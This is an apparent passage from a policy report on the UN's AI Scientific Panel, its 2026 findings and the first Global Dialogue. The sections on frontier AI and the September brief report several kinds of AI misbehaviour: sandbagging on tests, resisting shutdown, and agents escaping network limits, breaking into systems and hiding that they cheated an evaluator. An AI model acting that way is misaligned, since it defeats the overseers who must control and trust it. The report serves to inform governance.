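The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) that day, Iraq's delegate warned other states not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on capacity-building. He repeated that the bloc wanted a real part in nominations, a clear outcome from the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments.

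The United States let the text pass without a vote, though it could easily have asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States called a vote that same morning on another resolution, about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

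### What the Scientific Panel may do

Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest and continue to do so if appointed.

The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have picked the chairs. The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Panel can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

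The Scientific Panel must produce one summary report a year, which its co-chairs present at the Global Dialogue. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear states' views. The Panel may publish thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. These matter because AI changes a great deal between annual reports, though Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the reports.

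The Panel's reports synthesise and analyse existing research. ICC had asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research, while the G77 had wanted it to be able to commission studies, particularly on developing countries. The Panel has no mandate to test a frontier model itself or to demand a company's data, so where developers have published little, it can do little more than point out the gap.

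The Panel's reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", the same principle the IPCC works under. For example, the Panel can report that outsiders cannot check developers' safety tests, and can compare what different kinds of access would reveal, but it cannot tell governments to require access by law.

Governments don't seem to fully accept this rule. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, Uruguay, for the G77, asked whether the first report would contain concrete recommendations, including ones for developing countries. The EU asked how the Panel would, without exceeding its mandate, tell states that its findings clearly called for action. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records both questions. The rule is hard to follow because a neutral comparison of options can make one of them look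 like the only sensible choice.

### What the Global Dialogue may do

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. The zero draft scheduled the first meeting for September 2025 in New York, but the Assembly held only an informal launch that month, on 25 September, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. The first full meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026. The second will take place alongside a UN forum on science and technology in New York. The organisers plan to hold it in May 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The G77 had objected to moving the meeting every year, since poorer countries find it harder to attend a forum that keeps changing cities.

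Two days is a short time for the Dialogue. If each of the 193 member states spoke for three minutes, the speeches alone would take almost ten hours. The programme must also include the Panel's report, thematic discussions and contributions from companies, researchers and civil society.

The resolution includes seven subjects for discussion:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
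- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- ways to make countries' governance approaches work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

This is broad enough to cover almost any civilian AI risk, including loss of control over a frontier model. But the resolution's stated aim for all these discussions is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides. States can cite that aim to argue for spending the two days on computing power for poor countries, or cite the first subject on the list to argue for discussing dangerous capabilities.

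The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary afterwards. States do not negotiate the summary, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this reduces its political weight. But a summary is possible after two days only because no delegation can hold it up. The lack of negotiation also gives the co-chairs some influence, since they decide which proposals to report and how much support to say each one had.

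### The exclusion of military uses

Negotiators tightened the limit on military subjects over successive drafts. The second revision recalled only that the Global Digital Compact applies to the non-military domain. The third added that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. The UN General Assembly's fourth revision extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the adopted text keeps that wording. The limit is in the preamble rather than the numbered clauses, but officials have treated it as firm. Those preparing the first Dialogue told journalists in April 2026 that military uses fell outside its mandate.

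Global Partners Digital warned that excluding AI "for military purposes" could rule out many dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. The exclusion is probably narrower than that, because the wording refers to what people use a system for rather than what it could do in other hands. A commercial model that finds flaws in operating systems is still a civilian product even if an army wants it, and the Panel discussed such models in its preliminary report. Autonomous weapons and software that picks targets are clearly excluded.

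At a press conference in February 2026, a journalist asked Guterres about the use of AI in Gaza and other war zones. He said he hoped the Panel would clarify how people were using weaponised AI, and that the Dialogue could then discuss how to minimise the risks. The resolution does not allow the Panel or the Dialogue to do this work.

### What the resolution leaves open

The largest gap in the resolution is that it does not say who sets the Panel's rules of procedure. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that decides how experts prepare and approve reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. The AI Panel has no plenary. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke attributes the gap to governments failing to agree on a fuller set of principles and settling for a vague text because it was politically convenient.

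The members therefore had to decide for themselves whether to vote, who would review their drafts and how to report disagreements. When the Assembly appointed them, Britain's representative urged them to agree on such rules and publish them. Leaving this to the experts protects them from governments, but it also means no government has accepted their methods in advance.

The resolution also has smaller gaps. It has no procedure for replacing a member who resigns or removing one with a serious conflict of interest, and no rule on reappointment. The zero draft would have allowed the leading experts to serve a second term and given the first group shorter terms so that not everyone left together. The resolution includes neither provision, and all 40 current terms end on 11 February 2029.

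The Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Neither body has an expiry date, so both would presumably carry on if states decided nothing. Governments could use the review to propose changing the bodies, closing them or giving them more to do.

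### How the UN chose the 40 members

After the resolution passed, Guterres issued an open call for candidates, and more than 2,600 people applied, about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies screened them: ITU, UNESCO and the secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* calls this an independent review. It was independent of governments but hardly of the UN, since the same three bodies also supply the Panel's staff.

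In February 2026, Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 40 candidates. Their fields ranged from machine learning and cybersecurity to public health, child development and human rights. Ressa later said that they came from 33 countries. Governments nominated candidates, but the Secretary-General made the final choice. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole rather than on each candidate.

Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about an expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said the man had close ties to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because states voted on all 40 experts together, Ukraine could not oppose him alone, and it abstained. Voting on each expert separately would have avoided this problem, but states could then have voted down one another's candidates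 and upset the balance of regions and disciplines.

### The vote of February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, which the Assembly might well have appointed without one. On 12 February, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list alongside Russia and China.

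Before the vote, the American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She called both the Panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

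Parts of this objection don't fit the resolution. Neither body can regulate anything, and the Panel is not allowed even to recommend a policy. The charge of overreach is also legally weak, because the Charter gives the Assembly broad powers. The objection makes more sense as a view of priorities, or as a worry about what a modest panel might lead to. A government that expects its companies to dominate a technology has reason to be wary of a forum in which every other state has an equal voice. But the United States had joined the consensus on the same two bodies less than six months earlier, and the resolution had not changed since.

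The United States' vote had no effect on the appointments, and several delegations, including Mexico and the G77, publicly regretted it. The practical loss for the Panel was having to begin work with the United States openly opposed.

### Staff and money

Negotiators also argued over which part of the UN should serve the new bodies. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, lobby governments to enlarge their mandates and give self-serving advice. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to stick to administration and leave the content of reports to the experts. They were also unwilling to hand the secretariat to the digital office.

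The zero draft listed the digital office, ITU and UNESCO as sources of support. The second revision listed no office. From the third revision on, the text referred to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a network of UN bodies that work on AI.

In practice, Guterres returned to the original trio of the digital office, ITU and UNESCO. Each supplies members of the Panel's secretariat, which Gill, the technology envoy, coordinates. They also support the Global Dialogue, together with the Secretary-General's executive office. Sharing the work keeps any one agency from controlling the subject and draws on ITU's technical knowledge and UNESCO's experience with AI ethics. But because Gill coordinates the secretariat, the digital office probably has more influence than many negotiators intended.

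The resolution gave the secretariat no new budget, and by early 2026 the UN was already short of money because members had not paid all they owed. At the February press conference, a South African journalist asked Guterres how the UN could pay for a panel when it expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres said he was sure of finding funds for a purpose of such wide interest. He also expected states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. Asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he said it was a matter of obligation, not confidence.

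The clearest contribution since then has come from Spain, which offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. Members met in Madrid in April 2026, less than three months before their report was due. Bengio told the Assembly in June that they had settled the report's structure and scope there and formed a small group to handle urgent editing. He also asked states to keep paying for such meetings, which suggests that the Panel still had no secure funding for its next one. Its first full annual report is due in 2027.

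The resolution encourages companies, banks and foundations, as well as states, to donate, including towards travel for people from developing countries. Accepting company donations is in tension with one of the few points on which nearly all the negotiators agreed, that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies. The main safeguard is that contributions must be public, a condition that negotiators added in the third revision after the G77 had called for full transparency about funding. Governments could therefore see whether an AI company was paying for the Panel's work, but the resolution does not limit how much any one donor may give.

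## What did the Scientific Panel's first report find, and how sound was it?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growing capabilities of AI. It is 58 pages long, about 40 of them text, and covers subjects from crop forecasting to chatbots that encourage suicide. Most of its main findings hold up well, but the Panel says little about how sure its members were or where they disagreed.

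### How 40 people wrote it in four months

The members first met online on 3 March, when Guterres gave them a few months to settle their working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. They held more than 60 online meetings and the three-day meeting in Madrid. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said they had written the text in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May.

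The report's 386 references include journal articles, preprints (papers posted before peer review), AI companies' own documents, and data from groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities. Going by the list in the report, the members came from 37 countries, not the 33 that Ressa mentioned on another occasion. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies supported them, and three people from the United Nations University, who answered to the Panel on content, helped with drafting and editing.

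The Panel mentions no outside reviewers in its account of how it worked, and it treats consultation with other experts as a later step. It wrote the report in six weeks, which probably left no time for outside review, and some small errors got through. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the economics chapter uses 1940 and specifies that the figure covers only the United States. The same chapter gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, but its footnote describes 1.2% as overall productivity growth. Neither error changes a main conclusion, though a reviewer would probably have caught both.

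It is harder to tell how the members handled disagreement. According to the report's disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described it at the launch as the minimum that all of them accepted, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. These accounts don't quite match, since a text that members need not fully endorse is not necessarily a minimum they all accept. Neither explains what happened when members stayed divided. The Panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement, but the report rarely identifies questions that divided its members.

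### Findings in seven domains

The Panel does not grade its findings with fixed terms such as "high confidence", as the climate panel does. Readers have to judge how certain the Panel is from its wording and from a list of evidence gaps at the end of the report.

| Domain | Main finding | A figure behind it | How sure the Panel sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Sure about the past; no odds for the future |
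| Science, health, education, agriculture | AI built for one task helps where skills and institutions already exist | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease | Fairly sure, with conditions |
| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills and data; nobody knows who will capture them | Forecasts run from under 1% extra productivity in ten years to a tenfold rise in output | Unsure |
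| Security and environment | AI agents open new routes for attack; energy and water use are rising | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | Sure about cyberattacks; unsure about biological weapons and the environment |
| Human rights, information, democracy | AI makes persuasion cheap, and false claims persuade as well as true ones | Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive | Sure about experiments; unsure about effects on society |
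| Culture, autonomy, child safety | AI serves most languages badly, and sexual exploitation of children is growing | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes | Sure about documented harms; unsure about long-term effects |
| Management and governance | Rules and voluntary codes are fragmented, and few measure their own results | More than 40 types of instrument exist | Unsure whether they work |

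Some of the best evidence shows that the design of a tool matters more than access to it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised maths practice scores by 48%, and a tutoring system that gave hints raised them by 127%. In a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, and the tutoring system reduced this harm. Language also matters. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

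The economic evidence is thinner. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the difference could come from which workers the researchers counted.

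Evidence on persuasion comes largely from experiments. In one laboratory study, a model tuned for persuasion shifted the views of opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Outside the laboratory, researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. But the Panel acknowledges that how encounters with such material affect whole societies is poorly understood.

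### Frontier AI and loss of control

The Panel's first concern about frontier AI is that its abilities are hard to measure. Models can memorise published test answers, and they now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, so those tests can no longer show which of two very capable models is better. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Since models can deceive, one might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, either because somebody instructed it to or because it "chose" to. A low score would then give a regulator little evidence that the model lacks those abilities.

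AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, make this more serious. The Panel found that the risk of losing control grows significantly as developers give agents more freedom, and that current oversight cannot manage it. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones. It also doubted the usual remedy of having a person approve an agent's work, because adding a reviewer at every step doesn't automatically improve the outcome.

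Using AI to develop AI could shorten the time available to fix this. Developers reportedly used AI to write 75% of their new code. On a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. Better agents can help build still better ones, which would be harder to control. At the launch, Bengio called this a plausible scenario, not a forecast. He said companies might stop making progress the next month or the trend might continue, and he took no position on which would happen.

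The Panel's support for these claims is uneven. It cites a 2015 paper for the statement that control methods remain underdeveloped. It cites a 2024 survey for the claim about lying and cheating to avoid a shutdown, although researchers had since published much more direct experiments. The conclusions are still right, and the Panel could easily have supported them better. More importantly, the Panel does not list loss of control among the evidence gaps, even though nobody knows how likely it is. A minister could finish the report knowing that control is not guaranteed, but without knowing whether the members consider a serious failure likely.

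The Panel reviewed three partial remedies: private tests that keep changing, monitoring of systems after release, and interpretability (examining a model's inner workings). For example, researchers can train a second program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest. But outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them much deeper access than usual.

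### Deciding before the evidence is clear

The Panel calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may build rules on weak evidence and block something useful, but if they wait, the harm may already have happened and be impossible to reverse. Evidence can lag behind the technology. Bengio pointed out that each study of employment, for example, takes a year or two, by which time companies have replaced the systems that the researchers studied.

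His advice to choose policies that would work under several possible futures helps more with some decisions than with others. Outside testing, incident reports and trained officials would be worth having even if AI progress stopped, so governments can pay for them without agreeing on how AI will develop. A limit on training or releasing frontier models, however, would sacrifice a great deal if the danger were small, and might come too late if governments waited for proof. The Panel offers no threshold at which early signs of danger would justify such a limit, and choosing one would be a political judgement outside its mandate.

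### What it adds to the International AI Safety Report

The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Governments asked for that report at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to a summary by BISI, a British think tank. Like the UN report, the edition makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes.

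| | UN preliminary report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A General Assembly resolution, on behalf of all 193 member states | A request from governments at the Bletchley summit; Britain commissions the work |
| Authors | 40 members, under two co-chairs | More than 100 independent experts, under Bengio |
| Scope | Benefits and harms of civilian AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
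| Length | 58 pages, 386 references | 220 pages, 1,451 references |
| Review | No outside review described | Advisers from more than 30 countries and several international organisations comment on the content |
| Extreme risks | Short passages across several chapters; no probabilities | Separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, with the range of expert opinion |

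On frontier risk, the UN report adds little to the Safety Report. The Panel cites the Safety Report for several main points, including the dilemma and the finding that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A warning that appears in both reports therefore doesn't count as two independent confirmations.

The UN report has more than the Safety Report on benefits, languages, children's rights and the position of countries that cannot build or inspect the systems they use. It also has a different standing, because every member state belongs to the body that appointed the report's authors, and the co-chairs must present their findings to a meeting of governments. A diplomat from a country that had no part in the Safety Report can cite the UN report as work their own government helped set up.

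Bengio's position in both projects lets him bring the earlier team's work to a panel with little time, but it also gives one scientist unusual influence over what governments read. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) describes how Britain announced a £720,000 contract without competition for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and cited his role as chair of the Safety Report. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl complains that nobody has shown who checks how these roles fit together, not that any one of them is improper. At the UN, 39 other members and a co-chair from journalism dilute Bengio's influence, but it is hard to tell by how much without a record of their discussions.

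### Independence and evidence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most thorough criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the launch. Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she was unlikely to oppose the idea. She and her colleagues wanted to know how members weigh evidence, choose priorities and settle disputes. They also noted that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They argued that these omissions left outsiders unable to check whether anyone had captured the Panel, but did not claim that anyone had.

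Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's work. The Panel partly addressed this in a September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which rules out UN review or approval of its findings. The question of private interests remains open. Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. If all 40 members' declarations of interests were published, readers could judge how much such ties matter. The European Medicines Agency already keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

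Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of relying on the kind of evidence it distrusts. The Panel warns that developers design most of their own safety tests, yet much of its case about capabilities rests on material from developers or people close to them. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives a good example. The Panel's account of how Anthropic's Mythos model found old flaws in OpenBSD and other software relies on two Anthropic documents and a post by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which took part in the project. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't invalidate the Panel's case, since outsiders can examine a repaired flaw in public code. It is much harder for them to check how often the model failed or how much human help it had.

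Another of their objections, that the Panel stresses catastrophic risk and covers everyday harms in too little depth, is only half right. The chapters on jobs, rights, culture and social uses are together much longer than the one on security. But the Panel does not explain how it ranked its topics, and its leaders sometimes used stronger language than the report does. In the launch press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Ressa saying that the risks to "our species" were too high. By September she was calling for a more nuanced debate, and Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports both remarks, along with a warning against "investing in fear" from Joëlle Barral, a Panel member who works at Google DeepMind.

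McNeil (2026) sees a contradiction in the Panel's approach to development in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. The Panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, but it also promotes spreading AI to poorer countries, which would mostly have to buy chips, computing services and expertise from those companies. The Panel discusses ways to limit this dependence, such as models that countries can download and run themselves, or coalitions that pool money and computing power. These would reduce the dependence but not remove it, because a downloaded model still needs chips.

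Journalists at the launch complained, by contrast, that the Panel recommended too little. One asked why it had not called for an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. However, the members did not show this restraint consistently. They started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for such risks, and called a UN platform for talks with developers a "promising option". These are judgements about institutions, and they favour the organisation that appointed the Panel.

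### Does its definition of AI hide the people responsible?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI, which he compares with three earlier ones. In 2019, the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act brought back "designed". The Panel mentioned neither designers nor objectives and described systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience.

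Salvaggio thinks this wording presents AI as something that acts on its own, which draws attention away from the people who choose its data and purposes. He connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, which in his view also help companies by advertising the power of their products. Governments often copy definitions into law, and a law that treats AI as the actor may leave unclear who is responsible for harm.

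The rest of the report is much better on this point than its definition. The Panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, in a passage that Salvaggio himself quotes with approval. It also found that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, so private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Bengio said at the launch that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives", and that society can change them.

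There is also a technical reason not to return to the 2019 wording, which is that training can give a system goals that no human defined. This worries many safety researchers. But the Panel could have allowed for this and still mentioned the developers, for example by defining AI systems as machines that people build and train, and whose behaviour may differ from what those people intended. That would have answered most of Salvaggio's objection without weakening the warning about control.

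### The September brief and what events have overtaken

In July, the Panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for its next publications. Events led it to cover another subject first, and by the end of September it had published one brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which examines a security breach at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

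Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a dpa-AFX news report, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Panel drew on disclosures from both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

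The brief's simpler explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents with their own goals, which knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Training rewards a system for a high score, which it can sometimes get by cheating at the task or interfering with the scoring. The Panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

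The brief is also narrower and more careful than the July report. It covers one incident, separates what happened from what might follow, and compares safeguards from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any. The Panel released it as an unedited advance version and promised updates, and Guterres invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. Outside comment can improve the text, but only after governments have started using it.

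The incident made the July report's most important evidence on control out of date. The Panel could cite only laboratory cases of AI systems resisting shutdown. In September, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The breach had begun in May, while the Panel was still writing. So the evidence dilemma is partly a problem of access, because a company can have evidence before any public body sees it.

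Other statements about capabilities became outdated almost as quickly. The Panel listed complex, multi-step projects among AI's limitations, but the agents in the OpenAI incident sustained a long, coordinated operation. The Panel also expected agents to "soon" complete software tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, and by December the best agents often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report's account of Mythos, in which Anthropic limits the model to selected partners, was already out of date on the day of the launch. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June the United States government made Anthropic disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The government lifted the order after 18 days, just before the Panel presented its findings.

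## What did the first Global Dialogue produce?

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The formal product is an 18-page summary that the meeting's two co-chairs released on 8 September, because governments did not negotiate a text. The co-chairs found broad agreement that poorer countries need help with AI and that children need protection from it. The areas of agreement they listed include nothing specific about frontier AI.

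### Six months of consultations

The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. From January 2026 they consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups in regional, thematic and online meetings. On 18 March they sent a letter asking for views on the Dialogue's themes and structure. South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is one reply. The co-chairs received more than 1,500 written submissions. In over 500 of these, the senders asked for the process to continue after July, according to a UN press release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. The General Assembly had already decided on a yearly meeting, so they presumably wanted work to continue between meetings.

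In these submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking reflects only those who chose to write in, and a government that puts capacity-building first can still care a great deal about safety. The difference still matters because only states can commit themselves to common tests or reporting duties. Companies and campaigners can only write and speak, so the groups that most often put safety first have the least control over the outcome. A proposal on safety will probably need to offer something on capacity to win over enough governments.

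The two priorities overlap because a government must be able to test an AI system to supervise it, so money spent on trained evaluators would serve both. eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, reports that speakers in Geneva wanted help for developing countries with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least discussed AI divides.

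Other kinds of capacity-building would do less for safety. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, ended her speech in Geneva with the principle "capacity before compliance". She wanted access to computing power, AI in local languages and new voluntary funding, and she counted regulatory readiness among the gaps to close. Her principle is sensible if it means training regulators before writing rules. But governments could also use it to put off any rule until poorer countries have caught up, which may take decades.

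### Two days in Geneva

The organisers grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. They planned for a government and a non-governmental participant to co-chair each discussion. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two discussions ran at the same time on the first afternoon, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

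The timetable gave one hour to the Panel's report, two hours to statements by governments and one hour to a plenary that included companies and civil society. Government statements resumed on the second afternoon, but there still wasn't enough time. López said at the close that she hoped there would be more time to hear all the speakers, and staff then asked everyone to leave quickly because the meeting had run over.

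Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity, and transparency about AI's use of energy and water. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript, also records his proposal for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies would test for risks to children in any system that children can access, with independent oversight. They would stop their systems from generating sexual images of children, and detect and report such images. Their systems would connect a child in distress to a person who can help. Guterres also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue is limited to civilian AI.

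Some governments brought their own plans. Germany's digital minister announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. Chile proposed an international network of "sandboxes", supervised settings for testing AI, with common rules. Thailand offered itself as a place to try out AI governance. China's ambassador in Geneva spoke in the discussion on AI divides, according to the foreign ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). Shortly before the meeting, Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* listed executives from Microsoft, Google Research and the Indian company Infosys among the participants.

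Bengio told delegates that recommending policies was their job, and Ressa and seven other members then presented the findings of the Panel's report. The report seems to have had little effect on what governments said afterwards. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, shows that on the second afternoon the European Commission's speaker praised the Panel's work, but the ministers from Germany, Indonesia, Rwanda and the Maldives didn't mention it. Ministries had had the report for only a few days and may have written their speeches before reading it. In his closing speech, however, Tammsaar repeated the report's central warning about the pace of AI.

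### How many people took part

Published attendance figures range from about 2,200 to over 4,200, largely because they count different things. The highest figure comes from Tammsaar, who told the closing session that more than 4,200 participants had registered, from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 member states. Others then repeated it as the number who attended, including the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

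CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, from 163 national delegations and over 1,000 organisations. The UN's website also lists 163 delegations, so CADE's count is probably the best estimate of who took part. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 2,200 people from over 100 countries, but does not explain whom that figure includes.

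Even if the figure of 163 is right, at least 30 member states sent no delegation. But most of the 118 countries that had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN must have been in Geneva. The Dialogue clearly achieved the broad participation its founders wanted.

### Two catalogues and an unsigned pledge

At a press conference on the first day, a journalist asked whether the meeting would produce anything concrete. López named the co-chairs' summary and an AI partnerships hub, a voluntary online platform where states and organisations list projects they already run. The hub may help them find partners, but joining it creates no new obligations.

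UN agencies also launched an expanded AI Resource Hub, a catalogue of more than 1,000 of their own AI projects. It gives some idea of how well the UN can meet governments' first request. Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body. The catalogue had 508 AI tools and 498 research products but only 152 entries for training and reporting on results, so a ministry that needs trained staff will find far more research than courses.

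The Child Safety Pledge was the closest thing in Geneva to a specific commitment. Asked at a press conference whether it was ready for endorsement, neither the co-chairs nor Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, gave a date or named a company that would sign, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Baerbock told journalists that governments and companies should protect children now instead of waiting for 193 states to agree on a common framework, as Donmez (2026) also reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. That is good advice, but it implies that the Dialogue would be too slow to address the harm that worried its leaders most.

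### What the co-chairs wrote

López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which correspond closely to the four clusters. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces these areas.

| Cluster in Geneva | Subjects in resolution 79/325 | Area of convergence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and gain capacity as well as access |
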